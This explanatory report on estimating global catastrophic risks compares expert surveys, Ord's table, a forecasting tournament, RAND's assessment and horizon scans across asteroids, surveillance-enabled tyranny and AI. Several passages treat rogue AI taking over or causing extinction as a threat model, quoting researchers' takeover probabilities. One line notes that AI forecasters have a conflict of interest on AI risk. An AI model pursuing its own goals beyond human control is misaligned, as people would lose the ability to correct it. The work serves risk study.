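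Deliberate misuse is probably very unlikely. Making an asteroid hit Earth requires great precision, whereas any large enough change in speed can make it miss. The asteroid might take years to arrive, giving other countries time to notice it and push it away. An impact large enough to threaten civilisation would also ruin the attacker's own country. Still, nobody can estimate human behaviour accurately enough to show that the chance of misuse is below 1 in 120,000.

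Sagan and Ostro's argument supports continuing to search for asteroids and comets but not building a deflection system until astronomers find a threatening object. Waiting is fairly safe for large asteroids, which astronomers can usually detect decades ahead, but not for a comet detected only a year ahead. A reasonable compromise is to test deflection methods on small, harmless asteroids, as NASA has done, without keeping a system ready that could move a large one.

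Bostrom describes a much harder trade-off in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one with household materials. Among billions of people, a few would use such a weapon, so cities would not have lasted long.

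Bostrom considers several ways to protect a world with such a technology. Governments might try to suppress the dangerous research, but that is hard to do everywhere and for ever. They might try to change people's motives, but even a few exceptions would be too many. That leaves extremely effective policing, which would have to stop nearly every attempt in advance, and global governance strong enough to prevent any country from opting out. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI systems monitor the output continuously. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and acknowledges that surveillance and global governance could make tyranny more likely.

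The obvious objection is that this would give a future tyrant nearly everything needed to stay in power, including a worldwide authority with no free rivals, which makes a tyranny hardest to undo. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem on a smaller scale. AI surveillance might catch someone trying to engineer a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. Such surveillance might also make nuclear war more likely by revealing where countries hide their missiles.

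Whether surveillance would reduce existential risk depends partly on how well people recover from disasters. Bostrom's argument concerns the "devastation" of civilisation, such as the death of 15% of the world's population, from which it might recover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cheap weapon has a 10% chance of causing such devastation this century. Surveillance would cut this to 1% but add a 2% chance of permanent tyranny. If one devastation in ten were permanent, surveillance would raise existential risk from 1% to about 2.1%. If half were permanent, it would lower the risk from 5% to about 2.5%.

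Waiting is also worse here than for asteroids. Astronomers can list most of the large asteroids and calculate where they will be in fifty years, but nobody can predict everything that will be invented by then. A government that waited for a black ball to appear might have no time to build the defences, and one that built them in advance would have created the tools of tyranny without knowing whether anyone needed them. Narrower controls, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or tracking the few materials that a weapon requires, would protect against fewer technologies but be much less useful to a dictator, because they monitor purchases rather than people's whole lives.

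## How experts' probabilities are gathered, and how far to trust them

The comparison of surveillance with cheap weapons used invented probabilities. To estimate real ones for threats other than asteroids, researchers mostly have to ask people, and the answers depend on whom they ask, which outcome they ask about and how they word the question.

### The Oxford survey of 2008

In July 2008, people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median, or middle, answer for each disaster, so about half of the answers were higher and half were lower.

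| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Nuclear wars only | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

For AI, the median probabilities of a billion deaths and of extinction are the same. Respondents apparently thought that an AI system able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. For natural pandemics, the median for extinction is a hundredth of the median for a billion deaths. AI therefore ties for last in this table when risks are ranked by the chance of a billion deaths, and for first when they are ranked by the chance of extinction.

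Sandberg and Bostrom's list of risks included neither asteroids nor tyranny. When they invited people to add risks, several named totalitarian world government, and asteroid and comet impacts also came up, but without probabilities. The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 19%. Combining the causes in the table as if they were independent, and leaving out the nuclear row because "all wars" includes it, gives a combined probability of about 15%. That leaves roughly four percentage points for everything else, including tyranny and asteroids.

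Sandberg and Bostrom say readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". They don't state how many people answered. They also left out blank answers, so the medians are too high if some people skipped a question because they thought the chance was zero. The nanotechnology estimate is another reason for caution. Nanotechnology tied with AI in 2008, but specialists now say far less about it, and Ord's 2020 table puts it in a miscellaneous row.

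### Ord's table

The best-known estimates are the opinion of one philosopher, Ord, who gave figures in *The Precipice* for the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Aird (2020) includes his figures in a database of such estimates.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
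| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 each |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosions | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord's figure for AI comes from two judgements, which he explained in an interview that Aird quotes. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, which was similar to what AI experts and the public said in surveys. If that happened, he gave people an 80% chance of staying in charge of their future. Multiplying 50% by the remaining 20% gives his figure of 10%. He didn't go higher than 80% because the people trying to make AI safe were finding it extremely difficult. For nuclear war, he multiplied a 5% chance of a full-scale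 war by a 2% chance that it would end humanity's potential, which gives 1 in 1,000.

Ord's table ranks only two of the four threats, asteroids and rogue AI. Autonomous weapons have no row, and tyranny is only one part of the 1-in-50 row for other risks. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that the AI row might or might not include an AI system that faithfully obeys a power-hungry owner. If it does, a dictatorship built on obedient AI belongs in that row, at the top of the table.

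Ord's estimates put the risk from AI 100,000 times higher than the risk from asteroids. He wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* considers surprisingly precise for such a subject. But even if the AI figure were a thousand times too high, the risk from AI would still be a hundred times the risk from asteroids. Engineered pandemics, at 1 in 30, and the miscellaneous row, at 1 in 50, are so close that their order means very little.

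Other people's estimates differ much more for AI than for asteroids. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the chance that an asteroid would cause extinction or a permanent collapse within a hundred years at 1.3 in a million, almost the same as Ord's figure. For AI they gave 0 to 10%. They thought nobody could quantify the chance of such an outcome from bad global governance, their nearest category to tyranny. Other estimates for AI in Aird's database differ by a factor of a thousand, from James Fodor's 0.05% to Buck Shlegeris's 50%.

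These estimates can also be miscopied. Hadshar lists Fodor's estimate as 0.0005%, a hundred times lower than in Aird's database, probably because somebody read a fraction as a percentage. An error of that size is harder to notice in this field than in most others.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Roughly half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or catastrophic risk generally. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and then joined mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again.

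The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, and no one would be alive to reward if a forecast of extinction proved correct. For questions about the years after 2030, they therefore used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what other specialists and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately earned higher scores. The organisers also awarded prizes for good written arguments.

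For each threat, participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the chance of extinction, which included any fall in population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the medians for each cause. The Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the specialists' totals.

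| Cause | Who answered | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI | AI specialists | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| Non-human causes | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |
| All causes | Specialists | 20% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought that nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would kill everyone if it happened. For the superforecasters this is about 2% for nuclear war and 18% for AI, and for the AI specialists it is 25% for AI. So the two groups disagreed mostly about how likely an AI catastrophe was, and much less about whether one would kill everyone.

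The row for non-human causes combines asteroids with volcanoes and other natural hazards. Both outcomes are defined by deaths, so a permanent world dictatorship, or an AI system that ruled over a living population, would count as neither. None of the three exercises produced a separate figure for tyranny or autonomous weapons.

The Institute hoped that the two groups would persuade each other, and offered money for doing so, but few people changed their minds. The evidence suggests that their disagreement was mostly not about how soon powerful AI would arrive. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among AI specialists, so the specialists' figure was still six times as high.

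The gap between specialists and superforecasters was almost as wide for nuclear war as for AI. Nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure, and for AI the ratio was about eight. Participants who gave high figures for one threat also tended to give high figures for others. The disagreement therefore seems to be more about how to judge unprecedented disasters than about the facts of any one of them. People who start from the historical record usually give lower numbers than people who start from an argument about how the disaster could happen.

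The format may also have made persuasion harder. Some participants later complained about the workload and about having to argue through written comments instead of talking. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both the superforecasters and the specialists had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the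 actual results an average chance of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

Both groups underestimated some technologies but were too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air and about cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity, where the specialists were further off. Overall the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. Yet the typical individual did not beat two very simple rules, assuming that nothing will change and assuming that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal.

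For every threat, there was almost no correlation between how well people forecast the short-run questions and how high they put the long-term risk. Readers therefore cannot use the most natural way of deciding which group to believe about extinction, which is to compare their short-run accuracy.

Waiting will help less than one might expect. Suppose somebody now trusts the superforecasters and the AI specialists equally, and no AI catastrophe has happened by 2100. The superforecasters will have given that outcome a chance of about 98%, and the specialists 88%. By Bayes' rule, the observer should then give the superforecasters a weight of

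0.979 ÷ (0.979 + 0.88) ≈ 53%.

Nearly eighty years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence about which group's forecasts were more accurate. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, and would justify giving the specialists 85% of the weight, but it would come too late to be useful.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Some of the forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, forecast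 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94% by September.

The worst forecasting error was in pure mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

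"Almost everyone" is a fair description, with some exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that, in a survey about AI benchmarks in 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The survey's clearest miss was a cybersecurity test on which AI did 20 points better than expected. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. Most forecasters also expected little effect on employment and economic output so far, and Todd says they were right.

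All this concerns how capable AI will be, which is only one of the claims that an estimate of the risk from rogue AI depends on. Superforecasters who underestimated AI progress have good reason to raise their estimates of the danger, but the follow-up survey suggests they would raise them only a little. Even when they assumed that very capable AI would exist by 2070, they put extinction by 2100 at only 1%. To reach the specialists' figure, they would also have to change their minds about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them, and no benchmark has tested either question.

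AI systems can now do some of the forecasting. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that researchers do not yet know how far this success extends to less traditional questions. Like human forecasters, AI agents have no past extinctions to learn from, and they have a conflict of interest when forecasting the risk from rogue AI.

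### Three kinds of "10%"

Two prominent researchers gave much more alarming estimates in the autumn of 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that there was more than a 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI “could kill all humans”*, 2026). He meant within ten years, and he considered current risks low. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in November that the risk of AI taking over within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (quoted in Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

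| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

A newspaper could report Ord's, Hubinger's and Christiano's estimates all as "10%", but they cover different periods. Spread evenly over those periods, Ord's figure is about 0.1% a year, Hubinger's is about 1%, and Christiano's could be nearly 10%. None of the three thinks the risk is spread evenly, but the calculation shows how much the period matters.

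The estimates also cover different outcomes. Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and making the important decisions, with nobody able to stop them. He thinks many people would probably die, but his definition doesn't require it. That definition is close to how rogue AI is defined in this report, while Hubinger's estimate covers only cases in which nobody survives.

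Some estimates also depend on a condition that reports can easily leave out. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano said in a lecture in Toronto that the chance of a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible, and he hoped governments would slow it down. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger's figure applies if there are no proper safeguards, but other accounts give it without any condition.

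Hubinger and Christiano know the technology well and have seen more of the newest systems than the tournament's participants could have in 2022. That is a good reason to take their warnings seriously, but not to treat their numbers as measurements. When Christiano estimated in 2019 that failure to align AI would reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%, he called the estimate "kind of a random number" and said that anyone who asked him a second time would get different figures.

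### What the different methods can do

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods*, reviewed the methods behind 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards, among which they included collapse and some lesser catastrophes. They found that 45% of their sources, including all those on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion. They informally rated each method on how rigorously it uses the evidence, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small team can use it, and how useful it is to policymakers.

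| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
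| Structured discussion among experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Ord's table is mainly one person's opinion, though the quality of the evidence behind its rows varies widely. The Oxford exercise was a survey. The tournament, held two years after the review, came closest to structured discussion.

A *fault tree* starts from a failure and works backwards through everything that could cause it, joining the causes with "and" or "or". For the president's coup, an analyst would join the ruler, the weapons and the AI system with "and", then use "or" to add a separate branch in which AI takes control without a coup. The analyst multiplies probabilities at each "and" and combines them at each "or". A *Bayesian network* serves the same purpose but lets the chance of one event depend on others. It could show that a reckless government makes both a coup and careless AI development more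 likely. In 2020 nobody had yet applied such a network directly to existential risk. Where evidence is thin, the result depends heavily on the probabilities the analyst starts with.

A diagram or a formula does not make an estimate objective. Beard and colleagues describe two analyses of the danger that influenza research could start a global pandemic. Both used the same simple model, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

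Multiplying the median answers to two survey questions can give a misleading estimate of the combined risk. Suppose three people estimate the chance that superintelligent AI will exist and the chance that it would then cause extinction. The first says 90% and 10%, the second 50% and 50%, and the third 10% and 90%. Multiplying each person's two answers gives extinction risks of 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. But the median answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying those medians gives 25%, nearly three times as high.

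Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured discussion, especially the *Delphi technique*, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions in several rounds. After each round, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. People with extreme answers have to justify them, and everyone can revise. This exposes weak reasons, and anonymity protects people from a famous colleague's influence. But the answers may also converge because people want to agree. The tournament's failure to produce agreement was disappointing, but its participants were not simply conforming.

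The questioner can also affect the answers. The researcher David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and many dismissed the idea. He then asked for a fundamental reason why it could not happen and what properties such a disease would need. By the end, only one expert still called it impossible, now arguing that public health measures would always stop the disease in time. The questioning probably improved the others' answers, but a questioner who pushes hard enough could also lead people to the answer he expects.

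### Who answers, and what they have just read

People who think a threat is negligible seldom attend conferences about it, so surveys of specialists in catastrophic risk miss many of the best-informed sceptics. In the tournament, about 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that had warned about AI for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some specialists may have joined because the arguments were good, so this doesn't prove them wrong, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

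The superforecasters were also a select group. Participants with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted others' forecasts, gave lower estimates of every risk, and the top fifth of superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.088%. A better score might reflect familiarity with other forecasters rather than better judgement. Superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar suggests that this could simply be because they belong to a small community that has often discussed forecasts together.

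A larger survey avoids some of this selection. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%. Other respondents estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The second question covers only some of the cases in the first, so its median should have been lower. The survey predates the AI agents of 2026 and is now useful mainly as a record of opinion at the time and of how much the wording of the questions affected the answers.

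Wording had an even larger effect in a separate survey of the public that accompanied the tournament. People who estimated the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave answers about a million times lower than people who used percentages. People asked for a percentage probably think first of numbers between 1 and 99. A member of the Forecasting Research Institute's staff expected the effect to be smaller among specialists and superforecasters, who are more used to the questions or to probabilities. That is plausible, but even if the effect were a thousand times smaller, their answers would still differ by a factor of a thousand depending on the format.

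Aird warns that the estimates in the database are unlikely to be independent, because many of the estimators had talked to one another or seen earlier figures. If most of the estimates near 10% started from Ord's, it would be a mistake to count each one as separate evidence.

### Whether policy should use such numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar cases, by deriving it from a sound theory, or by personal judgement. For extinction caused by AI, only judgement is available. A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill with very rare events.

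A forecaster could overestimate the chance of every rare disaster a hundredfold and still have an excellent record, because the usual scoring method penalises such errors very lightly. The *Brier score* for a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the true chance of an event is 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1%, the score when nothing happens is 0.01², or 0.0001. A forecaster who says 80% for something that does happen scores 0.2², or 0.04, which is 400 times as large.

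Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to how such figures affect the public. Most people who hear "10%" from an alignment science lead will take it for an expert estimate like any other, but no established field has a record of predicting such an event. This is a fair criticism of how Hubinger's remark spread, though it would apply equally to an official who announced that the risk was practically zero.

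The main reply is that governments have to decide anyway. Beard and colleagues say that setting priorities, or accepting more of one risk to reduce another, requires some quantification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster causing $100 trillion of damage. It is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster, p, satisfies

½ × p × $100 trillion > $1 billion,

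which means a p above 1 in 50,000. An official who rejects the safeguard because nobody knows the probability is, in effect, acting as if it were below that. Refusing to state a number hides the judgement and makes it harder for anyone else to challenge.

The calculation also shows that an official may need a much less precise estimate than the debate suggests. The tournament's two groups put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38% and 3%, an eightfold difference, but both figures are far above 1 in 50,000. If a policy makes sense at either figure, the official doesn't have to wait for the groups to agree.

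Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that nobody can tell 1 in 50,000 from one in a billion, and that if the possible loss is large enough, the same arithmetic will justify almost any policy. This is their strongest point, and a good reason not to base a drastic or repressive measure on a very small guessed probability. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates. That is sensible, but someone still has to set the range by deciding which estimates are too extreme to include.

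These numbers are more useful for identifying large differences in risk than for making precise claims. They are too rough to show that rogue AI has a 10% chance of ending civilisation, or that it is three times as dangerous as an engineered pandemic. They give better support to the claim that AI is more likely than an asteroid to cause human extinction this century. Even the superforecasters, the more sceptical group, rated extinction from AI almost 90 times as likely as extinction from all non-human causes combined. The same people made both estimates, so a general tendency to guess high or low would partly cancel out. The surveys provide almost no information about autonomous weapons or tyranny.

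Beard and colleagues suggest publishing probabilities as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, which would make these differences easier to see. The panel states how likely something is and, separately, how confident it is in that judgement, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. An asteroid impact would have a very low probability with high confidence, while rogue AI would have a wide range, from below 1% to above 10% this century, with low confidence. In their study for the US government, Willis and colleagues went further and did not rank the threats by probability.

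## Rankings made without probabilities

In December 2022 the U.S. Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk, and the Department of Homeland Security gave the work to RAND. The law named six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It required estimates of likelihood only where they were "reasonably feasible and credible", so Willis and colleagues at RAND could compare the hazards in another way. Several other groups have since listed or ranked global dangers using impact scores, expert votes or simply their own selection.

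### RAND's common questions

For every hazard, Willis and colleagues asked which natural or human processes could lead to a catastrophe and what the consequences would be, including damage to societies and ecosystems as well as deaths. They also asked when the harm might come, whether the risk will change over the next decade, what people can do about it, and how good the evidence is. They took their answers from published research rather than from a poll of experts.

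| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Few data and little rigorous modelling | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |
| Asteroids and comets | Average intervals for each size | Geological record and telescope surveys | Steady or falling |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
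| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Pandemics | Natural ones becoming more frequent | Strong for natural ones, weak for engineered ones | Rising |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, patchy on when and with what global effects | Steady or falling |

RAND also plotted the risks by the geographic extent of their consequences and the quality of the evidence. Large asteroids and rogue AI could both do harm worldwide, but the evidence about asteroids is far better. The chart plots small, medium and large asteroids separately, and separates "unaligned artificial general intelligence" from AI's effects on other risks. This is useful because people who argue about "the risk from AI" often mean different items on the chart.

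A hazard's place on the chart suggests what kind of response makes sense. Governments can write detailed plans when the evidence is good, but when it is poor they need research and plans that they can change as they learn more. However, the chart has no numerical scale, and Willis and colleagues placed the hazards by judgement. Geographic extent also does not measure severity, since a disease that killed one person in a thousand in every country would be as global as an asteroid that killed everyone.

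### Why RAND did not rank by probability

Willis and colleagues don't make probability the main basis of comparison, partly because the evidence is sparse. Some of the risks are new, others have precedents only in the distant past, and others come from processes that scientists understand poorly. They doubt that even carefully structured surveys of experts would help much with these risks.

Sparse evidence is a good reason not to publish a single figure, but a report can still give a range. RAND's range for nuclear war, from negligible to over 80%, is very wide, but it is useful because it gives readers a reason to distrust any precise figure. RAND also gives frequencies for asteroids and supervolcanoes, so it did use some probabilities, though it declined to put all six hazards on one probability scale.

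The other reason is that the hazards come from very different processes, so comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Taken literally, this argument is weak, because a homeowner can compare the chance of a fire with the chance of a burglary even though they have different causes. A better version is that some of these probabilities depend on what people decide. A warning about war may change what governments do, whereas publishing the chance of an asteroid impact does not change the asteroid's path. A crisis can also make a month-old estimate useless. This is a good reason to publish an explanation with each probability, but not a good reason to omit the probability.

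An official who has to divide a budget cannot avoid probabilities so easily. Suppose the official can spend $100 million on asteroids or on rogue AI, and that either catastrophe would be equally bad. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the money would remove 10% of the remaining asteroid risk or 0.1% of the AI risk. Spending it on AI prevents more expected harm only if

0.001 × P(AI) > 0.1 × P(asteroid),

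which means that the AI catastrophe must be more than 100 times as likely as the asteroid catastrophe. Taking Ord's 1 in a million for asteroids and comets, P(AI) would have to exceed 1 in 10,000. Choosing AI in order to prevent the most harm implies that it does.

The threshold depends on the guess that the money would remove 0.1% of the AI risk, which may be no better than the guess about the probability. If the money removed only 0.001% of the risk, the threshold would rise to 1 in 100.

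Some measures help against several hazards. Stored food would save lives after an asteroid impact, a supereruption or a nuclear war, so a government can see that it is useful without deciding which of the three is most likely. But whether to spend the money on stored food or on hospitals still depends on the chance that anyone will need the food.

RAND's approach suits Congress's aim of helping federal agencies plan for catastrophes. Someone planning for an asteroid impact needs to know how much warning to expect and which services would fail, and a probability would be little help with either. The approach is much less useful for deciding how much to spend on each hazard.

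### How a horizon scan works

In November 2026 the journal *One Earth* published a horizon scan of global catastrophic risks, in which experts looked for emerging or neglected dangers. Cremades, one of its 30 authors, says Giuseppe Dal Prá of the Odyssean Institute and William Sutherland of the University of Cambridge led the work. The experts counted a risk as globally catastrophic if it could kill a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt systems that everyone depends on, such as food, energy or government.

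Sutherland has run yearly scans of conservation issues since 2009. They usually work like this:

1. Each participant consults colleagues and proposes a few issues, with a short written case for each.
2. Everyone scores the full list in private. The organisers turn each person's scores into ranks, so that a generous scorer has no more influence than a harsh one.
3. The best-ranked issues form a shortlist, and participants can ask to restore one that they think the others have overlooked.
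4. The group discusses each issue on the shortlist. People other than its proposer check the evidence, and the group may reword or merge issues.
5. Everyone scores the shortlist again in private, and the organisers combine the new ranks into a final list, often of 15.

The *One Earth* scan ranked AI integrated into nuclear weapons systems first among its 15 issues, "state capacity deficits" (governments too weak to do their job) second, and cascading failures of the global food system third. "Supercharged surveillance states" ranked seventh, and autonomous weapons deployed without adequate oversight ranked fourteenth. Five of the issues centre on AI and six on climate change.

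The list contains only the issues that did best, so autonomous weapons, in fourteenth place, still finished ahead of everything that the participants considered and left out. The ranks don't show how far apart the issues scored, so seventh and fourteenth might be nearly level or far apart. The published diagram shows each issue's score by the size of its circle.

Neither asteroids nor rogue AI is on the list. Asteroids are a long-known danger and there is already an organised search for them, so they hardly count as emerging or neglected. Rogue AI may have been left out for a similar reason, since AI was already one of the two largest topics in research on catastrophic risk. Participants may also have judged it unlikely, or preferred to propose more specific issues. Its absence is therefore weak evidence against ranking it first.

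The scan covered *contributors* to catastrophe, which need not be catastrophes themselves. A surveillance state, for example, might contribute to a permanent dictatorship, but ranking it seventh does not indicate how likely such a dictatorship is.

The ranks also depend on how finely participants divide the subject. The issue ranked sixth is people's declining ability to work out together what is true, and the ninth is the "collapse of the truth in the age of AI". If the group had merged them, the combined issue might have ranked higher, and another issue would have filled the empty place.

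The experts did the scan in 2024. Cremades says several of the issues, including autonomous weapons and surveillance, have since moved "from horizon to headlines". A new scan might leave out autonomous weapons because they are no longer emerging, even if they had become more dangerous. A horizon scan is useful for directing attention to things people have missed, but a government could make a serious mistake by treating it as a list of the greatest threats.

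### The World Economic Forum's survey

In August and September 2025, the World Economic Forum, which brings together business and political leaders, surveyed about 1,300 people in business, government, universities and other organisations for its 2026 report. Respondents worked from a fixed list of 33 risks.

For the Forum's report, each respondent chose the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026". Geoeconomic confrontation, which includes trade wars and sanctions, came first with 18%, followed by war between states and other state-based conflict with 14%. Censorship and surveillance received about 1%, as did natural disasters unrelated to weather, the category that includes asteroids.

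For the next two and ten years, people instead rated each risk's likely severity, meaning harm to the world's people, economy or environment, from 1 (low) to 7 (high). The Forum then ranked the risks by average score. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest climb of any risk. The same people used the same scale for both periods, so the difference must come from what they expected to happen between the two periods.

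It is harder to say what they expected. The category covers any harm from AI, including lost jobs and damage to businesses, so people could put it fifth without thinking about rogue AI. The 25-place rise may also be a smaller change than it sounds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 33 averages were spread evenly between 4 and 5. Neighbouring risks would be about 0.03 points apart, so AI could climb 25 places by gaining about 0.8 points if the other scores stayed the same.

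The word "likely" also makes the question ambiguous. Suppose a respondent thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone and will otherwise do little harm. That person could reasonably answer 1, because little harm is the most likely result, or 7, because the possible harm is enormous. Until 2021 the survey asked about likelihood and impact separately, so readers could see which had produced a high ranking. The scale also stops at 7, so a respondent who gives the top score to both extinction and a very bad recession cannot show that extinction would be worse.

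Rankings like this follow the news to some extent. The Forum reports that geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places in one year to lead the two-year ranking. That may have been a sensible reaction to a year of trade disputes, but the AI ranking could change quickly too. The respondents answered before the AI agent break-ins of 2026, so they might not rank AI 30th today.

### Choosing five risks

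The Global Challenges Foundation chose five risks for its 2026 report: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and near-Earth asteroids. Orback calls them "today's most threatening" global catastrophic risks to human life in *Welcome to the Global Challenges Foundation’s (GCF) Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026*. The choice can't rest on probability alone. According to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025), the five differ in probability, but each would have an enormous impact on large parts of humanity.

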